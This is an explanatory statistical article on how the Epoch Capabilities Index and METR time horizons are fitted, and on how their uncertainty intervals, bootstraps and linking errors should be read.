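If we set A's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0, the three models have capabilities of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.2. A curve for B with a slope of 0.32 and a difficulty of 3.4 reproduces all three B scores to within a percentage point. The difficulty gap between A and B has grown from 2.1 to 3.4. No model scored more than 40% on B, so B's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%, is an extrapolation that shifts a lot with the slope.

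The effect on a trend is larger still. Suppose a later model gets 80% on B. Its capability is 3.5 with equal slopes and 7.7 with the shallower slope, so the same scores imply a gain of either 2.6 or 6.9 since the weakest of the three bridging models. In practice B would have many more scores, including some above 50%, and these would determine the slope more precisely. But the slope remains uncertain for a new benchmark that only a handful of models have attempted, all of them scoring low. Ho and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

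### Fitting all the benchmarks at once

The ECI fit uses all the links between benchmarks together instead of chaining pairs. A model with scores on eight benchmarks links 28 pairs of them, and two benchmarks with no models in common are still connected through other benchmarks. If two routes between the same benchmarks each had an error of 0.53 logits and the errors were independent, their average would have an error of 0.37. Averaging reduces the error less when the routes pass through the same models, or through models from the same developer.

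Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at 1, predicts all 1,324 scores, and then adjusts the values to minimize the sum of the squared errors. A mild penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. Without it, a model with only perfect scores would have infinite capability.

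The estimates aren't unique until someone chooses a zero and a unit for the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D the same, so the predictions don't change. Doubling all of them and halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues removed the ambiguity by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

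The fit explained 86% of the variance in the scores and had a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. That is good for a model with one number per AI system, but chance alone would produce much smaller misses on a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

They varied several of their choices. Requiring fewer scores per model produced similar capability estimates with more outliers. Choosing another benchmark to fix the scale also changed little, which suggests the calculation is stable but doesn't test the data or the curve, since both stayed the same. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% gave an almost identical fit, with 87% of the variance explained. So the scores can't be used to tell which curve is right, even though the choice affects the distance between very weak and very strong models.

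Changing the period had a larger effect. The main analysis uses models from 2023 onwards, and adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the average rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower before 2023. The early data are also sparse, and the scale can stretch or shrink where only a handful of models link the benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also checked for inflated scores. Using benchmarks from 2024 or later, they fitted the models once on benchmarks whose results large developers had published and once on benchmarks whose results those developers had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so this is weak evidence of inflation. With nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test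 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

To draw the error bars in this first version, Ho and colleagues moved each model's capability away from its best-fitting value until the fit became 5% worse. A longer bar means that the scores constrain the model's capability less. But the 5% threshold is a convention, so the bars have no known probability of containing the true value and can't be used in a formula for the standard error of a trend.

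### The Bayesian version

Epoch announced a Bayesian version of the index on 4 November 2026, in a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. Epoch said it wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. The new version keeps the equation for the expected score and adds an explicit description of how far scores differ from it. It also gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value.

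According to Epoch AI's documentation from December, each score follows a beta distribution, a family of bell-like or skewed curves that stay between 0 and 1. Its centre is the expected score μ from the IRT curve, and its spread is

standard deviation = 2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise parameter, σ_b, which is the standard deviation of a model's score when its expected score is 50%. If σ_b is 0.1, scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, and by 6 points when it is 90%.

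Chance variation in a test of N independent questions has the same form, and σ_b = 0.1 corresponds to a test with only 25 questions. With 400 questions, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Epoch's prior for the typical benchmark is centred on 0.1, close to the misses that Ho and colleagues observed, so σ_b must cover much more than chance. It also includes differences in set-up and each model's particular strengths, including the ones that distort links, which is how linking error enters the new intervals.

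The Bayesian model gives nearly saturated benchmarks more weight than least squares does, because its noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale. A score of 95% leaves capability 2.3 times as uncertain as a score of 50%, compared with about five times under least squares. The extra weight is risky when a benchmark contains mistakes. If 4% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect AI model scores 96%, and the missing 4% lowers its estimated capability because the equation's ceiling is 100%.

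Epoch uses flat priors for capabilities and difficulties, wide enough to have little influence. The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical, meaning that the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes usually vary. A benchmark with many scores then gets a slope close to the one its own data would give, while the slope of a benchmark with few scores is pulled towards the typical value. In the invented example, this would pull B's slope up from 0.32 towards A's and shrink the later model's apparent gain. With so few scores, the result would depend heavily on the prior.

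The computer then draws complete solutions, usually 4,000 of them. Each contains a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, and solutions that fit the scores and the priors well turn up more often. Epoch publishes a model's mean capability across these draws as its ECI and takes the credible interval from the same draws. In draws where a benchmark is harder, the models that did well on it also tend to be more capable.

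This is probably what Epoch means by comparing models directly. Suppose two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points and depend mostly on the same hard benchmark, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, against 2.8 if the errors were independent. The two intervals can therefore overlap even when the ranking is clear. Someone with the draws can subtract one model's score from the other's in each draw and count how often the result is positive, but the published intervals alone aren't enough to work this out.

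Epoch has also tightened the rule for including a model in the index. The older rule, given in Epoch AI's FAQ, required four benchmark results. The December documentation requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as the one for guessing. A model with ten scores above 95% and three between 10% and 90% would have qualified under the old rule but fails the new one. A new frontier model may therefore not get an ECI if too few benchmarks are hard enough for it. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside the 10% to 90% range.

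Each edition refits the whole index, so a model's value can change even if it has no new scores. Epoch AI's September table, which puts GPT-4 at 126.2, predates the Bayesian version. Subtracting that value from Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November gives about 48 points, but the two values come from different editions, so the difference includes any change the refit made to the scale. Both ends of a trend should come from the same edition.

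### The two reference models

Capabilities in the raw draws have no natural unit either, so Epoch converts each draw separately:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The two reference models have no uncertainty on the ECI scale because the formula gives them the same scores in every draw. Their raw capabilities are as uncertain as those of other well-tested models, and the conversion transfers this uncertainty to the scores of every other model.

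A third model might have a raw capability of 2.5 in two draws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.0 in both, but GPT-5 is at 2.0 in the first and 2.2 in the second. The third model's ECI is then 160 in the first draw and 155 in the second, although its raw capability is the same in both.

The effect grows with distance from the reference models. If the true gap between them is 5% wider than the fit suggests, a model at 174 should be at about 172, while one at 126 hardly moves. A 90% interval for a recent record-setting model therefore describes its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, in units of the distance between those two, rather than its position on an absolute scale. The 20-point gain from one reference model to the other has no uncertainty only because the scale fixes it, so it isn't unusually certain progress. Anyone fitting a trend line that gives more weight to models with narrower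 intervals has to watch for this, because the two reference models have intervals of zero width and would get infinite weight.

Epoch could have picked other models or other numbers, and it says it may revisit the choice, which would change its points per year. In comments on its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch specified that the reference is GPT-5 at its medium setting. Ho and colleagues list only the high setting, which is 0.84 of their units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we ignore the difference in setting, one of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so their 0.55 units a year is the same rate of progress as roughly 13 ECI points a year.

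A ratio of two rates doesn't depend on these choices. Suppose someone replaces every ECI value by a + b × ECI, with b greater than zero. The constant a drops out of any difference between two models, and every rate of progress is multiplied by b. If the rates in two periods were s₁ and s₂, the new ratio is

(b × s₂) / (b × s₁) = s₂ / s₁

If the reference models were set at 100 and 200, Epoch's September rates of 14 and 6 points a year would become 70 and 30, but their ratio would still be 2.3.

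The same cancellation happens within each posterior draw. The gap between the reference models varies from draw to draw, but this variation multiplies all the rates in a draw by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The uncertainty of a slope ratio is therefore the spread of the ratios calculated in each draw. Combining separate intervals for the two slopes as though they were independent would include uncertainty about the reference gap, which cancels in the ratio. The cancellation holds only for straight-line conversions, because stretching one end of the scale more than the other changes the ratio.

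### What the credible intervals take as given

The posterior covers the noise in individual scores and the resulting uncertainty about difficulties and slopes. It therefore includes the linking error that comes from having these particular bridging models, assuming that each score deviates from the curve independently.

That assumption makes the intervals too narrow when benchmarks resemble each other. Ho and colleagues describe the extreme case of a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty. The fit treats the halves as two pieces of evidence and gives those questions twice the weight, although the split adds no information. Three of the five benchmarks that Epoch ran itself for the original version test mathematics. A model that is unusually good at mathematics scores higher than expected on all three, as with the three questions about one text in PISA. GPT-6 Astra, for example,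 had an ECI of 166 in September but scored 170 on Epoch's separate index for mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks is the largest assumption behind the posterior. One model's good luck on one benchmark is part of σ_b and partly averages out over many benchmarks. But if new models as a group have improved more in mathematics than in writing, an index with more mathematics benchmarks would show faster progress. The interval around each model would not reflect this, because the fit has no term for a strength shared by a whole generation of models.

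Anthropic's internal version of the index shows how much the scores depend on which benchmarks are included. According to the web page *Epoch AI*, which summarises Anthropic's account, this version uses Epoch's code and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

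The fit also assumes that the scores in the table are accurate. Epoch extended the scale backwards by adding older benchmarks with scores from developers' reports, while it runs many of the newer evaluations itself or gets them from independent leaderboards. Developers may have published their better results, which would make the early models look too strong and the progress since then look too small. Allowing for noise around the curve would not correct this bias.

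Ho and colleagues made a first estimate of how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks alone can therefore change the rate by about a fifth in either direction, even when every version draws on the same pool of 38.

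## Bootstrapping an index over benchmarks and models

A bootstrap of a stitched index can resample the questions within each benchmark, the benchmarks themselves, or the models. The resulting standard errors can differ by a factor of ten or more, but a chart may label the interval from any of them "90% interval".

### What each kind of redrawing measures

Resampling a benchmark's questions estimates how much a model's score would have changed if the benchmark's makers had written other questions of the same kind. Ho and colleagues could not do this for the ECI because many benchmarks publish only an average score. As a rough estimate, a model scoring 50% on a 400-question test has 2.5 percentage points of chance variation, or about 0.7 ECI points if the benchmark has a slope of 0.15. This variation is small, and it shrinks further when a model has scores on many benchmarks.

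Resampling benchmarks is the counterpart of PISA's linking error. It estimates how much the trend would have differed if Epoch had collected another set of tests from the same pool.

Resampling models is harder to interpret because models both link the benchmarks and form the trend line. The models that link benchmarks are clearly a sample, since others could have linked the same tests, but the points on the trend line may not be, depending on the question. If the question is how fast the record rose between 2023 and 2026, there is nothing to resample, because the record-setting models are the ones that companies released. If the question is how fast the underlying technology is advancing, or where it will be next year, then it was partly luck that a strong model came out in March and a weak one in June, and the error should include that luck.

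### How the errors add up

An invented example shows how much each method misses. Nine record-setting models come out at three-month intervals over two years. Each has a result on all 16 benchmarks, already converted to a common scale in points. A result can depart from a steady common trend for three reasons:

- The model as a whole is better or worse than the trend, with a standard deviation σ_M of 1.5 points.
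- The benchmark shows faster or slower progress than the average benchmark, with a standard deviation σ_B of 4 points a year.
- The model suits that particular benchmark unusually well or badly, with a standard deviation σ_MB of 6 points. Statisticians call this the interaction.

Averaging each model's 16 results and fitting a straight line through the nine averages gives a slope with the variance

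Var(slope) = σ_M² / S + σ_B² / B + σ_MB² / (B × S)

B is the number of benchmarks. S, the sum of the squared differences between each release date and the mean date, is 3.75. The model term is 0.6, the benchmark term is 1.0 and the interaction term is 0.6. They add up to 2.2, and the true standard error is the square root of that total, 1.5 points a year.

The various bootstraps would give, on average:

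| What the bootstrap redraws | Variance | Standard error (points a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions within each benchmark | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Each model's own scores, separately for every model | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Whole models | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Whole benchmarks | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Models and benchmarks together | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| *True value* | *2.2* | *1.5* |

Redrawing only the models leaves out the benchmark term, because every draw uses the same 16 benchmarks, and redrawing only the benchmarks leaves out the model term, because the models stay fixed.

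Redrawing each model's scores separately, rather than redrawing whole benchmarks, misses most of the variance due to the choice of benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark overstates the ability of all the recent models. Redrawing whole benchmarks sometimes removes it for every model at once, and the slope drops. If every model gets its own draw, the benchmark is removed for some models and kept for others, so the changes to the slope mostly average out.

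Redrawing both at once gives too large an error. A score then appears in the new dataset as often as its model came up multiplied by how often its benchmark came up. Each of these counts has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, but their product has a variance of about 3, so the interaction enters three times. Running all three versions of the bootstrap makes it possible to correct for this:

V = 2 × (V_models + V_benchmarks) − V_both

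In the example, the corrected variance is 2 × (1.2 + 1.6) − 3.4 = 2.2, which is the true value. The correction is exact only for simple averages and large tables. In a real index it is an approximation, and the result can be negative if the three variance estimates are noisy. A cautious analyst can report the uncorrected variance and note that it is probably too large.

### Related benchmarks and related models

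The calculation so far treats the 16 benchmarks as independent. Suppose instead that they form four groups of four, such as four mathematics tests and four coding tests, and that rates of progress within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The benchmark term grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5, and the true standard error rises from 1.5 to 1.9 points a year. A bootstrap that redraws single benchmarks would miss this increase, so it has to redraw whole groups, just as PISA's critics wanted to leave out whole texts.

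Resampling benchmarks in groups requires deciding which ones belong together. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which independently refits the index with four dimensions instead of one, offers a possible starting point. Its axes are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps) and "legacy QA". But four groups are too few to resample, because a standard deviation estimated from four independent values is typically off by about 40%. Ten to fifteen smaller groups would work better, and more than one grouping is worth trying.

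The frontier has too few developers to resample models by developer. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set records in Epoch AI's table from September 2026. A bootstrap over developers would leave out OpenAI in about a third of the draws, and the trend in those draws would describe a hypothetical industry without OpenAI. Resampling by model family, such as all versions of GPT-5, is a workable compromise, although different families from one developer can still share strengths.

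### The full procedure

A bootstrap of the whole index would work as follows:

1. Sort the benchmarks into groups and the models into families before looking at any slopes.
2. Draw benchmark groups with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, and keep every benchmark in a drawn group. Draw model families in the same way.
3. Give each score a weight equal to the number of times its benchmark group came up multiplied by the number of times its model family came up.
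4. Fit the index to the weighted scores. Keep the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks and throw away the capabilities.
5. Hold those difficulties and slopes fixed, and estimate the capability of every released model from its scores on the drawn benchmarks.
6. Convert the capabilities to the ECI scale, using this draw's values for the two reference models.
7. Put the models in order of release and pick the record-setting ones again.
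8. Fit the trend line through them and store its slope.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 at least 1,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the stored slopes form a 90% interval.

Step 5 is needed because an ordinary draw omits any given family about 37% of the time, and the scale can't be fixed without GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a similar two-stage calculation for the separate mathematics and coding indices. The calculation takes the difficulties and slopes from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from the relevant benchmarks.

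Step 5 treats the models as a sample of bridges between benchmarks but keeps the list of released models fixed. The bootstrap would also include chance variation in what companies released if only the drawn families could set records in step 7 and the two reference models were used only to set the scale.

The procedure takes little computing with least squares. Ho and colleagues report that one fit takes several seconds at most, so 1,000 fits of five seconds each would take less than an hour and a half. The Bayesian version needs far more computing per fit. Epoch AI runs four chains (separate runs of the sampler), each with a 2,000-step pilot and then a 1,500-step main run, and repeats the main run with more draws if the chains give inconsistent results.

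### Leaving out one group at a time

The jackknife is an alternative that requires less computation. It works as it does for PISA, except that the analyst leaves out groups of benchmarks instead of texts and refits the index and the trend each time.

Suppose there are eight groups and leaving them out one at a time changes the slope by −0.6, +0.4, +0.2, −0.2, +0.4, −0.4, +0.2 and 0 points a year. The squares of these changes add up to 0.96. Multiplying by the jackknife's scaling factor of seven eighths gives 0.84, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.9 points a year. This takes eight fits instead of a thousand. It also identifies the group with the most influence. Here that is the first group, whose removal lowers the slope the most, and the reason should be investigated.

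The scaling factor depends on the share of benchmarks each refit leaves out. The spread of the slopes is roughly the standard error if every refit drops a random half of the benchmarks, but it has to be multiplied by 1.7 if every refit drops a quarter. This scaling also applies to the 100 refits that Ho and colleagues ran on random subsets, so the range of those refits is not automatically a 95% confidence interval for the choice of benchmarks.

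The jackknife works poorly for step 7 because the list of record-setting models changes abruptly. Leaving out one group often doesn't change the list, which makes the error look too small. Occasionally two models swap places, and the slope jumps. I would trust a jackknife more for the average capability of a fixed set of models than for a trend in records.

### Three things that break

A bootstrap draw can omit every benchmark that links two periods. Suppose three of 38 benchmarks have scores for both the 2023 models and the 2025 models. Resampling individual benchmarks misses all three about 4% of the time. If the three belong to one group out of ten, resampling groups misses them 35% of the time. The fit still returns a slope, but it is meaningless because only the penalty on extreme estimates sets the distance between the 2023 and 2025 models.

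Throwing these draws away makes the interval too narrow, since they occur because the link is weak. It works better to give each group a random weight from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 than to count how often the group was drawn. These weights have the same mean as the counts and about the same variance, but they are never zero, so every draw keeps every link. The most extreme slopes are still worth checking, in case a link had almost no weight.

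If a resample draws a benchmark twice and a Bayesian fit treats the copies as separate benchmarks, the intervals become too narrow, as they do when one benchmark is split into two halves. The remedy is to weight each benchmark by the number of times it was drawn, take only the best estimate from each refit, and calculate the error from the spread of those estimates.

The third problem is that a record score tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy scores. In Epoch AI's September table, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Their 90% intervals were all about 6 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8. If all four models were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be 1.9 points above the true value, or about seven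 weeks of progress at 14 points a year. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the bias would be 0.8 points.

Close calls like this are common. The table lists 13 records for reasoning models and 10 for other models, and six of the 21 steps from one record to the next are smaller than one point.

A constant bias would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope is wrong only if the bias differs between the start and end of the trend, for example because more companies compete near the frontier now or because the early scores are noisier. These effects work in opposite directions, so the slope could be too steep or too shallow.

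The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias. If it redraws scores, it adds new noise to the noise already in the data and then picks the highest values again, so the redrawn records tend to be even higher. If it redraws models and takes their capabilities as given, the best model appears in 63% of the draws and no draw can exceed it. The distribution of the redrawn record therefore has a spike at the observed record and a tail only below it.

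One remedy is to split the benchmarks into two halves, use one half to decide which models set records and the other to estimate how capable those models are, then swap the halves and average the results. A model's luck on the first half does not carry over to the second, provided that related benchmarks stay in the same half. Each half must link the whole period by itself, which the older data may not support. A simpler option is to track the average of the best models from the three leading developers. One lucky score affects this average less, but the average no longer measures the trend in the record.

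### How this compares with a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian posterior needs no resampling, but it takes the set of benchmarks as given. This is also true of Epoch's version, even though the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels come from shared distributions. Those distributions describe only how steep and how noisy benchmarks tend to be, and don't allow for faster progress on one benchmark than on another.

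Epoch AI also makes no assumptions about how capability relates to release date or developer. This is sensible for an index that people use to measure progress over time, since the trend should come from the scores.

One could add a term for a model's strength in particular kinds of test to the equation for the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C + δ − D)))

Here δ is the model's extra strength in the test's benchmark group, and it varies across groups with standard deviation τ. C then means capability across all groups of this kind, including ones that are not in the index. If τ is 3 points and there are nine groups, this adds an error of 3 / √9, or 1 point, to each model's capability, no matter how many benchmarks each group contains. For a trend, δ would also need a part that grows with release date. Otherwise, the fit would treat faster progress in mathematics as independent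 chance variation in each model.

Richer statistical models are harder to fit. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, four of ten runs settled on a second solution. The two solutions differ by a few months to years on when AI models overtake various groups of humans. An interval from a single run would reflect only one of them.

Both methods also require specifying what the benchmarks are a sample of. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, so a test gets in partly because current models still fail at it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the tests depend on the systems they are supposed to measure. Resampling Epoch's 41 benchmarks shows how much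 the result depends on which of them happen to be in the index, but it can't add the kinds of test that nobody has built.

### Epoch's published intervals

Epoch's intervals became much narrower between the analysis with data to December 2025 and the edition of September 2026. The 90% intervals for some of the models, calculated from the tables that Epoch AI published with each, were:

| Model | Data to December 2025 | Width | September 2026 | Width |
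|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-65B | 89.8–113.6 | 23.7 | 101.7–114.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 114.6–132.7 | 18.1 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 117.9–130.6 | 12.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 6.5 |
| o1 | 139.9–143.8 | 3.9 | 140.9–143.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 151.5–158.4 | 6.8 | 151.3–155.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

GPT-4's central estimate hardly moved, from 125.8 to 126.2, but its interval shrank by half. If the data were independent, that would take about four times as much data. LLaMA-65B's interval shrank by almost as much, although few people were still testing it in 2026, so new scores for the old models are unlikely to be the main reason. The newer models may have helped to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties more precisely. The two editions also used different data, because the older one included models from before 2023, some with only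 three scores. A change in how Epoch calculates the intervals could have contributed as well. The narrower interval therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's position is now twice as certain.

In both editions, the intervals tend to widen with distance from the reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150), but distance is not the only factor. GPT-4o is 1.2 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has an interval of 6.5 points, while GPT-5.1 is 0.4 points below GPT-5 and has an interval of 2.3 points. The scores evidently provide a weaker link between the older models and the rest.

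Many older models' intervals are also lopsided. GPT-4o's estimate of 128.8 is 4.6 points above the lower end of its September interval but only 1.9 below the upper end. This suggests that the redrawn fits usually place such models lower than the main fit does. A trend that starts with them would then be steeper in most draws than in the published result. Comparing the average redrawn slope with the original would show the size of this shift.

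### What the 500 bootstrap samples redraw

Epoch AI refitted the September trend line to each of 500 bootstrap samples of the ECI. It does not specify in its description what it resampled, and the original paper does not clarify this because its error bars came from a sensitivity analysis.

If Epoch redrew whole models in the ordinary way, only 40% of the samples would contain both reference models, so it probably didn't redraw models, or else made an exception for those two. Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity still uses the older least-squares method. According to Epoch AI, the joint fit for that index yields 200 bootstrap samples of the benchmark parameters, which suggests that the method re-estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes in every sample.

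Epoch does describe how it resamples for the single-domain indices. It takes a draw from the posterior of the general index, holds the benchmark parameters fixed, and resamples each model's own results with replacement, ten times per posterior draw. If the 500 samples work similarly, they cover mostly the interaction and leave out most of the error from the choice of benchmarks. In the invented example, they would give a standard error of 0.9 when the true one is 1.5. If they instead redraw whole benchmarks, they come much closer to PISA's linking error.

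Resampling a model's own results also works badly when the model has few results. A model can get a domain score from as few as two benchmarks. With two, half of the draws count one benchmark twice, and the bootstrap captures on average only half of the variance. With four, it captures three quarters.

For the trend in the analysis with data to December 2025, Epoch AI used a different method, which was to resample the dataset, pick the record-setting models again and refit the trend line. Epoch AI does not describe refitting the index itself, so it most likely resampled models and treated their ECI values as exact. If so, the interval for the slope includes uncertainty from which models companies happened to release, but not linking error.

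The September interval for the rate of progress has roughly the opposite gap. It includes errors in the ECI values but leaves out the scatter of the record-setting models around the line, which Epoch adds only to its forecast for the next model. That scatter alone gives the slope of a straight line through the 13 reasoning records a standard error of about 0.6 points a year. Part of the scatter comes from errors in the ECI values, so adding the two variances would count some of the error twice. A bootstrap that redraws benchmarks and models, with the correction for the interaction, would avoid most of that double counting.

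## How uncertain one model's time horizon is

METR publishes a 95% interval with each time horizon. For most models, it extends by a factor of about two in each direction, and for the strongest ones by more. The interval mainly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in METR's suite. It doesn't account for the choice of curve, the scoring of attempts at cheating, or errors in the human completion times, each of which can change a strong model's horizon considerably.

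### From task results to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the three collections that METR's tasks come from. The shortest tasks are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. Version 1.1 of the suite, from January 2026, has 66 of the very short tasks, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench.

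METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. This is the average on a logarithmic scale, so times of two and eight hours give four hours instead of five. If there is no usable human time, a researcher estimates the length, which is common for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, METR had measured times for only five.

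An AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits this curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

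METR estimates h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the earlier horizons, whereas in the ECI a new model's scores can change the values of all the others.

Some tasks are very similar, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword. METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

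The fitted curve also gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80%, the formula is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1 and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86.

Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so they aren't independent measurements. If a model starts passing some very long tasks, the curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved. One of the study's main authors points this out in a note that METR published in January 2026. He adds that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains.

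### What the bootstrap includes

METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which samples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. For each resulting sample, METR recomputes the weights and refits the curve. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, most of them for these intervals.

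Chance variation between attempts at the same task adds little to the uncertainty. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes half of its attempts at each mixed task, and each task gets eight attempts, differences between tasks account for 94% of the variance in the success rates. An unlimited number of attempts would reduce the standard error of the average success rate by only 3%, whereas doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by almost 30%.

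The interval therefore mostly reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is the counterpart of PISA's linking error. It estimates how much the horizon would vary if METR had drawn other tasks and task families from a similar pool.

Two models' errors are correlated, as in the ECI, because a task suite that happens to be easy raises both horizons. This makes a comparison between the models more precise than if their errors were independent, but METR runs the bootstrap for each model separately, so the published intervals don't show by how much. The January note says the error bars for such comparisons are "a bit smaller", but that it still makes little sense to care whether a model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

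### Too few long tasks

METR's intervals have become lopsided as models' time horizons have approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and the other figures are from METR.

| Model | Date of the figures | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
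| GPT-4 (March 2023) | January 2026 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first suite | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min – 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 12 h | 5–66 h | 5.5 |
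| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 3.4 |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show the benefit of more long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite, and the upper end of the interval fell from 20 hours to 12. METR added Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and that model was so strong that even the new suite had too few long tasks to measure it precisely.

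METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a slope of 0.59. With these values, the formula gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, which is about the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The predicted success rate drops to 20% only when tasks take about 120 hours. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough to show where Opus 4.6 mostly fails, and the 50% point depends heavily on how the curve continues beyond the data.

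*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example from a different set of tasks, which Astra had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word). The set had few long tasks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, with an assumed score of zero on each, reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes, although Astra's results on the real tasks were unchanged.

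The first suite also had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that the best models' horizons moved through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at the six tasks of two to four hours. Its fitted horizon of about an hour was a compromise between those results. If the 14 tasks alone determined a horizon, passing one more of them would raise it by nearly 40% at a slope of 0.86. The rest of the suite reduces this effect, but critics had good reason to say that people were drawing large conclusions from very little data.

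They also warned that a developer could inflate the measurement, even unintentionally. The topics of the HCAST tasks are public, and many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers train for anyway. Such training could raise a model's horizon more than its general ability. The bootstrap can't detect this because it always draws from the same topics.

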